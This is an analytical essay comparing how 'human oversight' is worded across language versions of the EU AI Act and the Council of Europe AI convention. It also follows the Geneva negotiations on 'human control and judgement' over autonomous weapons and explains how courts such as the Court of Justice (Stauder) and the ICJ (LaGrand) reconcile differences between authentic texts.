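When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors through the AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute. Most European companies will therefore encounter the convention, which has two authentic languages, through a regulation that has 24. A German company does not need an authentic German word for "oversight" in Article 8 of the convention, because the German text of Article 14 of the Act, which binds it, uses *Aufsicht*.

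The French version of the AI Act also separates the two duties better than the convention does, using *contrôle humain* for the overseer and *surveillance* for the market authorities. The EU's declaration does not name its mechanism for Article 26 of the convention, but the obvious candidates are those authorities and the AI Office. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the EU would probably have to rely on the explanatory report, which allows oversight functions inside government bodies.

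The Act demands more than the convention for high-risk systems, but less for most others. Article 14 of the Act requires that an overseer can override the output and stop the system, and Article 8 of the convention requires neither. But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, whereas Article 8 covers any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EU can argue that sorting systems into risk categories is one way to meet Article 8's call for requirements that suit the risk. That seems reasonable, provided that the categories do not leave out systems that seriously affect people's rights.

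Timing could be more awkward, because if the convention entered into force in May 2027, the EU would need "oversight requirements" in place seven months before Article 14 starts to apply to recruitment software and other Annex III systems. The problem would last longer for older systems, which the convention does not exempt. A town hall may keep using benefits software from before Article 14 starts to apply without meeting that article until August 2030. Data protection law's limits on automated decisions would fill part of the gap.

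### Three languages in Switzerland

Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025 and had not ratified it by October 2026. It is a good test of the vocabulary because, as a country outside the EU, it cannot simply leave the choice of words to the AI Act. Swiss federal laws are equally binding in German, French and Italian. Only French is also an authentic language of the convention, so a Swiss implementing law would give legal force to a German and an Italian word for oversight as well.

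For institutional oversight, the name of Switzerland's financial regulator uses *Aufsicht* in German, *surveillance* in French and *vigilanza* in Italian. If the Swiss parliament followed this existing pattern for Article 26 and borrowed the AI Act's terms for oversight by a system's users, the French law would use *surveillance* for the regulator's oversight and *contrôle* for the users' oversight. The Italian law would use *vigilanza* and *sorveglianza* respectively, and the German law would use *Aufsicht* for both.

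The German version would then be the ambiguous one, although *contrôle* usually causes the confusion. Adding the adjective *menschlich* (human) would remove the ambiguity for operators, as it does in the AI Act. But Article 8 also covers audits and certification, where the adjective would not work and the German law would have to state who does the checking.

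## Human control and human judgement in talks on military AI

The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence and the AI Act excludes military systems, so states have had to find other words for the human role in using weapons. They do most of this in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts that reports to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaigners, many governments and the Red Cross want "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Group's draft combined control and judgement, and in its last week of talks, which ended on 4 September 2026, delegations argued at length about which word should come first.

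### Meaningful human control

No treaty defines "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. In comments on a draft from July 2024, Article 36 (2024) described the problem as the user's lack of knowledge as well as power. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon gives it a general "target profile", such as the outline of a tank, but does not choose "or even know" exactly what it will hit, when or where. Article 36 wants states to ban any weapon that lacks meaningful human control.

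Human Rights Watch also called for an explicit ban on such weapons in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). It would have accepted the phrase in the Geneva draft, because "the characterization is more important than the specific term". *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, treats understanding how a system functions as a key part of meaningful human control. On that view, "meaningful human control" is closer to the French *maîtrise* than to *contrôle*, since it combines power with understanding.

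The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, also uses the phrase, for example in the full title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), but its proposals are much more specific. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

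The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but not while it takes children home that afternoon.

In the last week of talks, the ICRC told the Group that humanitarian law (another name for the law of armed conflict) requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A mortar crew, for example, cannot steer a shell after firing it, but the crew can choose where and when to fire, and that largely decides who gets hurt. The ICRC does not insist that anyone control the weapon itself,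 so critics who take "human control" to mean a person with a joystick are objecting to a requirement that is not part of its position.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, a US Defense Department policy from 2012. Its 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. They have also said that such judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise it by deciding whether, where and why to use the weapon.

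The directive requires senior officials to review most weapons that would select and engage targets without an operator, first before development and again before the armed forces use them, but it does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. It also requires such weapons to keep to a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and to stop or seek further instructions if they cannot. As internal policy, it binds only the US armed forces, and the department can change it without asking another government.

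Definitions that Pakistan gave the Group in September 2025 show the practical difference between judgement and control most clearly. The South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21) reports them in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Judgement means answering legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. By these definitions, an officer who thinks hard before launching a missile but cannot intervene afterwards has exercised full judgement but only partial control.

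### How the Geneva text changed from 2024 to 2026

The Group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The draft's key phrase went through at least five versions.

| Date | Phrase |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | context-appropriate human involvement and judgement |
| Early 2025 | context-appropriate human control and judgement |
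| December 2025 | context-appropriate human judgement and control |
| July 2026 | human judgement and control |
| September 2026 | control and human judgement |

"Involvement" is the weakest of these nouns, since even the technician who loads a weapon is involved in using it. Some governments liked the word because it was so broad. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation said it would have preferred "human involvement", as the United Kingdom did, but could agree to "human control and judgment". Article 36 (2025) welcomed the newer wording and considered its link between human control and compliance with international law central to the text.

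In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, the sentence begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed". The stated purpose is to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The draft then lists measures that states "should" take:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
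- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

The chair had also moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part with obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This was tidier, but it made the phrase look more like a new rule, which several military powers did not want. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that some delegations still opposed concepts of human control in March 2026.

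#### The argument about word order

In the last week, In den Bosch proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The problem was that "human" now stood only in front of "judgement". The draft of early 2025 had also put control first, but it had "human" in front of both nouns.

Israel supported the change. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, could suggest "a form of ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Israel argued that people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the planning of a mission. The United Kingdom also supported the change, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that the judgement must stay human.

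Norway was "very skeptical" of the change, and Pakistan preferred the old order. Pakistan thought that judgement should come first because it determines what the law requires, and control then puts that into effect. It also warned that if the text put "human" before "judgment" but not before "control", a reader could conclude that a machine might control itself. Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked states to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece, Canada and Colombia also had doubts but could accept the change, partly because the next sentence of the proposal made clear that humans exercise the control.

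The next sentence caused a more serious disagreement. The chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon would comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan objected that an officer could satisfy this rule by making the determination in good faith before launch, whatever the weapon then did. Norway pointed out that the law requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, so a judgement made before launch may need revising. It wanted people to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgements, "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

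Singapore was worried about a similar Irish proposal, under which people would keep that capacity throughout the weapon's operation. Air defence systems may have seconds to react to an incoming missile, and no human can intervene meaningfully in that time. Norway replied that its wording did not demand constant direct control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. This answer seems good for air defence, where the law can hardly demand a second judgement within three seconds, but less reassuring for a weapon that stays in the air for hours.

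#### What the Group adopted

The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September with the reversed phrase. In den Bosch presented it to the preparatory committee for the treaty's review conference a few days later. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and it specifies how people exercise them. (The speech-recognition software turned the first mention of the phrase into "controlling human judgment", which would be a very different requirement.)

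The fear that a machine might legally control itself is probably exaggerated. Even Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), summarises the report as affirming that "human control and judgment" are required, which restores the word "human" before "control".

Delegations also disagree about what they accepted. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey said that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Turkey's reading does not bind other states, but it shows how little the phrase commits a government that reads it narrowly.

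The deletions from the text matter more than the word order. Hankyoreh 21 compared the adopted report with the draft of June 2026 and found that several safeguards had gone:

- the ban on using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires;
- the requirement that people be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works;
- the limit on how many attacks it can carry out by itself;
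- the rule against substantial changes to its targets or mission unless a human makes or authorises them.

Hours before the adoption, Turkey was still stating for the record how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters, so the last of these rules may have been kept in a weaker form.

The first two deletions removed much of what the ICRC meant by "meaningful". Its working paper had called predictable and reliable targeting functions "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". The United States argued that the ban on unpredictable effects duplicated another paragraph. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the information available, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. Austria found the objections hard to understand, since the ban had long been in the draft without complaint and in its view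 only restated existing law.

### Disputes of substance and disputes of translation

Britain, Israel, Norway, Pakistan and Singapore disagreed about continuing control because they wanted different things, not because of translation. They argued about it in English and understood one another quite well. Israel was content with limits that people set before launch, while Norway wanted people to be able to act if they changed their minds after launch.

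The position of "human", on the other hand, is largely a problem of English grammar. French adjectives usually follow the noun and agree with it in number. In "le contrôle et le jugement humains", the plural *humains* applies to both nouns, while in "le contrôle et le jugement humain", the singular most naturally applies only to the judgement. A French translator therefore has to take a side in the argument between Pakistan and Israel by adding or omitting the "s". Because the "s" is silent, delegates listening to an interpreter would not notice the choice, but in Spanish they would hear the difference between *humano* and *humanos*.

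"Meaningful" is harder to translate. The literal French choice is *significatif*, which usually means large enough to matter. *Véritable* (genuine), which Maxwell found in European texts on algorithms, describes whether control is real rather than how much of it there is. A captain who makes one real decision, to launch, has *véritable* control, but whether it is *significatif* is debatable. France avoided the problem in its 2025 submission to the UN by using *contrôle humain approprié*, which combines the American adjective "appropriate" with the campaigners' noun "control". Latin American and Caribbean governments meeting in Costa Rica in 2023 used the Spanish *control humano significativo*, which suggests quantity, as *significatif* does in French.

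The French word *contrôle* again causes difficulty here, because it can mean a mere check. In a 2024 report on autonomous weapons, A/79/88, the UN Secretary-General repeated a call for a ban on those that operate without human control or oversight. *Contrôle* could translate either noun, so a French version needs a second word to distinguish them, as recital 27 of the AI Act does with *supervisé*. Similarly, Russian *kontrol'* often means checking or monitoring, while *upravlenie* is the usual word for directing a machine or commanding troops. Chinese and Arabic separate the ideas more easily. Chinese has *kòngzhì* for power and *jiāndū* for supervision, and Arabic has *saytara* and *raqāba*. Diplomats can agree to depart from these ordinary meanings, but any protocol in the treaty's six languages would need one agreed noun in each.

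In September, Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day a speaker from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing traceability, for example, as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The terms were still removed from the report. The Group could have adopted or improved the definitions if vagueness had been the only objection, so some states presumably disliked the duty the terms described as well as the wording.

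The report's description of an autonomous weapon may be another example. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text has components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the chair as saying that the new words have the same meaning and avoid terms that delegations may understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. A distant sensor that passes data to a missile battery may operate together with the battery without being functionally integrated into it, so the new wording could cover far more equipment.

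### A loitering munition with no further contact

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a crew launches one to circle a valley for two hours. They set the type of target beforehand and cannot contact the munition after launch.

The munition meets the September 2026 report's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". It meets the definition even though the crew chose the type of target, because In den Bosch recorded on the last day of the talks the Group's understanding that the definition includes a system that picks its own targets from a category or class. It would be different if the crew had identified a particular enemy formation and sent the munition to attack it.

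Whether each formula is satisfied depends heavily on the target. The table compares three targets: military radars in an empty desert valley, civilian lorries the enemy is using to carry ammunition along a public road, and people carrying rifles.

| Formula | Military radars | Lorries carrying ammunition | People carrying rifles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as campaigners use it | Arguably yes, if the crew understand how the munition recognises a radar | Doubtful | No |
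| The ICRC's proposals | Yes, if the crew can limit the effects | No | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Probably, after senior review | Depends on the commander's judgement | Depends on the commander's judgement |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Yes, if the munition disables itself in time | Unclear | Probably not, since people are not "military objects" |
| Geneva report, September 2026 | Probably | Depends on the general law of armed conflict | Depends on the general law of armed conflict |

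Even the stricter formulas can allow the radar attack. Two hours is not too long in itself, because the ICRC told the Group that the draft measures set no precise limit on area or duration. The lack of contact would not rule out the attack either, because the December draft accepted a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism in place of a command from the crew. A munition that disables itself after two hours would therefore comply. The deleted limit on the number of attacks would not have affected a single munition that carries out one attack, but it would have mattered a great deal if the crew had launched two hundred.

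The ICRC's specific rules would exclude the other two targets. They would rule out the attack on the lorries because a lorry that carried shells at nine o'clock may be carrying vegetables at half past ten, and the attack on people because the munition might fail to recognise a surrender. Hankyoreh 21 adds that a system trained to recognise fighters with rifles may have learned to look for people holding anything long and thin, such as an umbrella or a crutch.

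The American phrase, "human judgment", and the one adopted in Geneva, "control and human judgement", do not rule out either target. They leave the decision to the commander, who must still follow the law of armed conflict. That law forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, so a careful commander might well refuse both attacks under any of the formulas, but these two phrases would do little to stop a less careful commander from launching.

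The wordings are hardest to apply when circumstances change after launch. Suppose the target is a radar, and ninety minutes into the flight a column of refugees stops beside it. Under Israel's proposed wording, the crew exercised control indirectly when they set the limits, and the launch remains acceptable if the use complies with humanitarian law. Under Norway's wording, the crew must be able to act on a new judgement when the law requires one, which this crew cannot do. So if they could foresee that refugees might pass through the valley, they should have chosen a shorter flight or a weapon they could recall. Both wordings allow the launch in an empty desert.

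The munition would probably remain under human *maîtrise*, the French term, although a strict reader could question whether anyone has command of a munition they can no longer reach.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Group's report went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had called for negotiations on a binding instrument by September, including 70 states that made up a majority of the treaty's parties. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

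The parties decide by consensus, so majority support was not enough. The legal news service Jurist reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

The conference instead gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

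The conference set no binding standard of human control, and the new mandate leaves the Group to draft the substantive provisions. The September report is an obvious starting point, although Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" to that text at the last minute. States that want the deleted safeguards back will have to persuade the governments that opposed them.

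A better phrase alone is unlikely to do that, because Russia already accepts "human control". Its delegate told the same committee, through an interpreter, that human control over how these weapons function is an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but that its forms and methods should be "left up to states to decide". Russia could sign a protocol that mentioned "human control" but listed no measures without changing anything its forces do.

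## How courts settle differences between language versions

A French company might read *contrôle humain* in Article 14 of the AI Act as an occasional inspection, while a German authority reads *menschliche Aufsicht* as a duty to watch and step in. A court cannot settle the dispute by defaulting to the version in its own language. EU law and treaty law each have a method for resolving such differences, and under both, judges start by assuming that the versions express one rule.

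### The EU method

The Court of Justice first dealt with diverging language versions in 1967, in the *Van der Vecht* case. Van der Jeught (2025), in *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law*, recounts that the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, wanted to treat the French text as authoritative because the preparatory documents were in French. The Court instead read the Dutch text in light of the other three versions, and it has kept to that approach.

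The method has four steps:

1. Compare the versions. In cases of doubt, a court may not interpret one of them in isolation.
2. Let no version prevail by itself. A language does not gain weight from having more speakers, according to a summary of a judgment on excise duty in the legal database Lexploria.
3. Give terms a meaning independent of national law. Even where all the versions agree, a legal concept may mean something different in EU law from what it means in Germany or France.
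4. Where the versions diverge, decide by the purpose and general scheme of the rules, meaning what the law is for and how its parts fit together.

The method is easiest to follow in the European Court of Justice's *Erich Stauder v City of Ulm, Sozialamt* (1969). A Commission decision had allowed member states to sell surplus butter at a reduced price to people on welfare, who had to hand over a coupon. The German and Dutch versions of the decision required a coupon in the buyer's name. The French and Italian versions required only an individualised coupon (*bon individualisé* in French), which could carry a number instead. Stauder, who qualified under a scheme for people disabled in the war, objected to revealing his name to the shopkeeper.

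The versions split two against two, so counting them could not settle the question. The Court looked at the aim of the coupon, which was to get the butter to the right people. It held that "the most liberal interpretation must prevail", as long as it achieved that aim. It also refused to accept that the authors "intended to impose stricter obligations in some Member States than in others". The drafting history supported this reading, because a committee had proposed dropping the name and, according to the Commission, nobody had updated the German and Dutch texts. Member states could therefore put names on the coupons but did not have to.

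### When a national court must ask the Court of Justice

National courts decide most disputes about EU law themselves. Any of them can ask the Court of Justice to interpret a provision, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed normally must. In *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982), the Court of Justice allowed an exception where the answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. But national judges had to be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to courts in other member states, and the Court reminded them that interpretation involves comparing the language versions. A full comparison became unrealistic once the EU had 24 official languages.

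The Court relaxed this requirement in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), a dispute about the price of a cleaning contract for the Italian railways. A court of last instance does not have to examine every language version, but it must bear in mind the divergences it knows about, especially verified ones that the parties have pointed out. In *Preliminary references and the right of courts of last resort*, Koutrakos (2021) explains that an alternative reading casts doubt on the obvious one only if it is sufficiently plausible. A court that decides not to refer a question must give its reasons, and its state may have to pay damages if it breaches the duty to refer.

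In practice, someone has to point out the difference between the language versions. A bank in Lille arguing that *contrôle effectif* demands less than the German *wirksam beaufsichtigen* (to supervise effectively) would have to show the judge both texts. The judge might still find the argument too weak to refer to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which would be reasonable given what the rest of Article 14 requires.

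### When a party relies on a faulty version

Comparing language versions changed the result for Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch farmer charged in 2005 with illegally tethering calves. The Dutch version of the EU's rules on calves referred to *kettingen* (chains), and Endendijk had used rope, so he had a decent defence on the Dutch text alone. *The duty to compare language versions of EU law* (Van der Jeught, 2026) describes how the Court of Justice compared the versions in 2008. The English "tether", the French *attache* and the German *Anbindevorrichtung* (tethering device) were all more general, so the Court held that a calf is tethered whatever it is tied with.

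A party may lose even if the version in its own language is clear. The Court of Justice of the European Union gives an example in its 2023 guide to multilingualism at the Court. The Italian text of the EU's competition rules prohibited agreements with an anticompetitive object "and" effect, while all the other versions had "or". In *Ferriere Nord* (1997), the Court applied "or" to an Italian company, although it accepted that the Italian text was unambiguous.

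In *On Air Media*, decided in October 2025, two Romanian companies kept subsidies they had received because of an error in the Romanian version of a state aid regulation. That version had "at least three years" where the others had "less than three years". As a result, the companies, which were struggling and had existed for 13 and 18 years, each received about €1,945 to which they were not entitled. The Commission corrected the Romanian text in 2021, and Romania then demanded the money back. The Court of Justice held that the correction applied retroactively but that the companies could keep the money, because nothing in the Romanian wording had given them a reason to check the other versions, the Romanian authorities had granted the aid under the same wording, and the Commission had approved the aid scheme.

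Van der Jeught finds this hard to reconcile with the Endendijk case, where the Dutch text also seemed clear, and argues that individuals and companies should have no duty to compare language versions. The difference may be that public authorities had encouraged the Romanian companies to rely on the wrong text. If so, a company would be much safer following a lenient reading of Article 14 in its own language after a regulator had accepted that reading.

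### Why Article 14 probably sets one duty

Applied to Article 14, the method would run roughly as follows:

1. The headings diverge, and none of them prevails over the others.
2. Human oversight is a concept of EU law, so neither the German Civil Code nor French administrative law determines what it means.
3. Paragraph 2 gives it one purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
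4. Paragraph 4 lists the same five capabilities in each version, from understanding the system to stopping it.
5. So the duty is the same in every member state, and the purpose and the list define it.

Article 14 almost certainly imposes the same duty in every member state, because the Court in *Stauder* ruled out stricter obligations in some member states than in others. Recital 3 of the Act's French text also mentions "obligations uniformes pour les opérateurs" (uniform obligations for operators) as a means of avoiding a fragmented market. The purpose and list in Article 14 are more useful for establishing what that duty is. Under them, a French overseer must be able to do more than inspect, and a German overseer more than watch.

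A few verbs differ between the lists, such as *remplacer* (replace) in the French. A court would treat these verbs the same way as the headings. For example, a student rejected by software might lose a university place unless somebody entered a new decision before a deadline. Cancelling the rejection would not prevent that harm, so a court might well require a way to replace it, even in Germany.

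In *Stauder*, the Court accepted the most liberal interpretation only on condition that it achieved the aim of the rule. That condition weakens the argument a provider could make that a mere check is enough everywhere because *contrôle* can mean one. A person who can check a system's output but cannot reject it or stop the system prevents very little harm. It is also unclear who should benefit from leniency here. Leaving names off butter coupons spared people on welfare some embarrassment and did little harm to anyone else. A lenient reading of Article 14 would help companies but give less protection to the people the article is meant to protect.

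The method could affect how courts interpret the two-person check in paragraph 5. The German text forbids a deployer to act "solely" on the basis of an unconfirmed biometric match, while the English and French texts have no equivalent word. A German casino that turned a visitor away after one guard had looked at an identity card would be in much the same position as Endendijk. A court would probably disregard "solely" unless many of the other versions share the German wording. The paragraph is meant to add a safeguard, and deployers could easily avoid it if one guard's glance at an identity card were enough.

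### What comparing the versions cannot settle

Some of the hardest questions about Article 14 arise in every language. The Act does not define "effectively", and neither the French *effectif* nor the German *wirksam* specifies how effective oversight must be. Paragraph 2 requires oversight to prevent or minimise risks, but it sets no threshold. If a nurse catches seven out of ten dangerous mistakes by a hospital's triage software, and would catch nine with a better screen, a court would have to decide whether seven is enough.

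The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in the European Commission's English text of paragraph 4 leaves more room for disagreement, for example over whether a product needs a stop button. The Court of Justice interprets EU law, but national courts apply it to the facts, so a court in Lyon and a court in Vienna could apply the same interpretation and reach different conclusions about the same product. To a company, this would seem like two different duties, although the words *contrôle* and *Aufsicht* would not have caused the difference.

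The list also does not specify how often a person must intervene, because it covers only what overseers are able to do. If a lender's staff override its software twice in a year, the software may be excellent or the staff may have stopped paying attention. A French lawyer could argue from *contrôle*, in the sense of a check, that someone must examine the outputs regularly. A German lawyer could reach much the same result from the continuing responsibility that *Aufsicht* implies. Both would have a stronger argument from paragraph 3, which ties oversight measures to the system's risks.

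These gaps do not undermine the argument for a single duty, but they make a single duty less useful to a company than it sounds. An engineer who knows that the duty is the same in Paris and Berlin still does not know how good the oversight has to be.

### Treaties and the LaGrand case

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the general rule for treaties such as the Council of Europe's AI convention or a future protocol on autonomous weapons. Each authentic text has equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one prevails. The translation scholars Prieto Ramos and Pacho Aljanati note that equal authenticity presumably means considering the different versions when ruling on a provision.

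Under Article 33, the interpreter also presumes that the terms have the same meaning in each authentic text. If a comparison shows a difference in meaning, the interpreter first applies the ordinary rules, considering the usual meaning of the words, their context, the treaty's object and purpose and, where necessary, its drafting history. If the difference remains, the interpreter must adopt "the meaning which best reconciles the texts", taking into account the treaty's object and purpose.

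The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, used this rule in a case about an execution. Arizona courts had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death, and the authorities had not promptly told them of their right to help from the German consulate. After Arizona executed Karl, Germany sued the United States on 2 March 1999. The next day, the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until it had decided the case, but Arizona executed him that same day.

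In the International Court of Justice's *LaGrand Case* (2001), the United States argued that the court's orders for provisional measures were not binding. Article 41 of the court's Statute, its founding treaty, allows the court to "indicate" such measures. The English text describes these as measures that "ought to be taken", which can sound like advice, while the French text uses "doivent être prises" (must be taken). The two texts are equally authentic, and the judges applied the Vienna Convention's rule on reconciling texts as customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the Convention, such as the United States. They reasoned that the Statute exists so that the court can settle disputes by binding decisions, which it could not do if a state were free to destroy the right in dispute before the judgment. They therefore held that the order was binding and that the United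 States had breached it.

The stronger wording prevailed in *LaGrand* and the milder wording in *Stauder*. In both cases the judges chose the reading that served the rule's purpose, so a party cannot predict the result just by checking which language version sounds stricter.

#### Applying the rule to "oversight" and "contrôle"

Suppose two parties to the Council of Europe convention disagree about Article 8. One relies on the English word "oversight" and has set up regular audits. The other relies on the French word *contrôle*, in the sense of power, and complains that nobody can stop the first party's systems. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they must presume that the two words mean the same thing. This is fairly easy, because both can mean supervision, and the Council of Europe convention's explanatory report supports that meaning by defining them in nearly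 the same terms. There would probably be no difference left to reconcile.

The second party might cite *LaGrand* to argue that a power to stop systems protects human rights better. But in that case, treating the orders as merely advisory would have defeated the purpose of Article 41. Audits do not generally defeat the purpose of a convention that lets each state fit its requirements to the risk. The argument would be much stronger for a system that can do serious harm within minutes, but it would then rest on the risk, and a lawyer could make it just as well from the English text.

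### Why few differences reach a court

Most people who apply these laws consult only one language version. Van der Jeught doubts that national judges, who work mainly in their own language, notice every inconsistency, and found in a limited study that Dutch judges do not look for them systematically. Compliance officers have even less reason to compare versions. Van der Jeught also cites research that found that 36% of the consolidated versions of EU regulations concern corrections, nearly all of them to particular languages. The Romanian mistake in *On Air Media* went uncorrected for more than six years.

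Courts also take years to rule. Endendijk's prosecution began in 2005 and the Court of Justice ruled in 2008. Germany waited over two years for the judgment in *LaGrand*. Article 14 will not apply to any system until December 2027, so a ruling on it is unlikely before about 2030.

#### Pending cases on the AI Act

No case about the oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act appears to be pending before the Court of Justice. The closest cases come from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria. In Case C-806/24, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the Act covered the company's automatic fee calculation. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the Bulgarian court asked 17 questions and that the customer had raised human review among other issues. But the first question concerns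 the right to an explanation in Article 86(1), according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025).

Case C-245/25 concerns software that helps an expert write a report for a court. One question in the case combines Article 86(1) with "the principle of human oversight/verification", according to the website EU Law Radar. An answer could therefore address oversight, but it would not necessarily clarify Article 14, where "verified" describes only the two-person check on biometric matches and "oversight" covers much more.

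Neither case looks likely to produce a useful ruling. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, treated both as undecided in May 2026 but thought that neither could yet succeed under Article 86. In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union had already dismissed another reference from a dispute between the same telecoms company and customer, *'YETTEL BULGARIA' EAD v FB* (2025), as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had not provided enough information.

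#### Texts without a court

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. In *LaGrand*, they had done so through an optional protocol to a treaty on consular relations. The United States withdrew from that protocol in 2005. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons contains no equivalent clause. Two states that have accepted the court's general jurisdiction might still be able to bring a dispute over a future weapons protocol, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel do not accept it.

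Article 33 does not apply to political declarations on military AI or to the report that the Geneva experts adopted in September 2026, because these are not treaties. Diplomats can still borrow the article's reasoning. Turkey and Norway can keep interpreting "control and human judgement" differently, and no court can settle the disagreement unless both countries consent.

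## Whether the wording changes what companies and authorities must do

No court or regulator has decided a case on the difference between "oversight", *contrôle* and *Aufsicht* in Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not apply until December 2027. For now, the best evidence of whether the wording matters is the advice that official bodies have published, and that advice is not consistently stricter where the wording is stronger. The most demanding advice comes from Spain, where Article 14(1) uses *vigilar* (to watch over), one of the mildest verbs among the larger EU languages.

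### What official bodies recommend

The Spanish AI agency's guide, AESIA (2025), explains Article 14 to providers and deployers paragraph by paragraph. In France, Barot's *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (2024), written for the innovation lab of the data protection authority (CNIL), reviews research on how people work with algorithms. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regulates how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines why oversight so often fails, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the lessons into a self-assessment.

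| Source | Term | Meaning | Who acts, and when | What could serve as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AESIA | human oversight (*vigilancia humana* in Spanish) | participation, control or command by people | The provider builds the mechanisms. The deployer chooses how much the system does alone, usually with a person validating each action. | 32 documents, such as manuals and governance procedures |
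| Barot | human supervision, oversight and intervention | a real ability to detect errors, depart from the output or stop the system | The person making the decision, ideally after forming their own view | No list, but experiments on how well people spot errors |
| EDPS, 2025 paper | human oversight | at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene | Providers and deployers, mainly before an output takes effect | External audits, including of how often staff simply follow the system |
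| EDPS, 2026 checklist | human oversight, but "human intervention" in the title | measures to minimise harm to individuals | EU institutions, during and after the system's operation | Records of overrides, reaction times, samples of decision logs |

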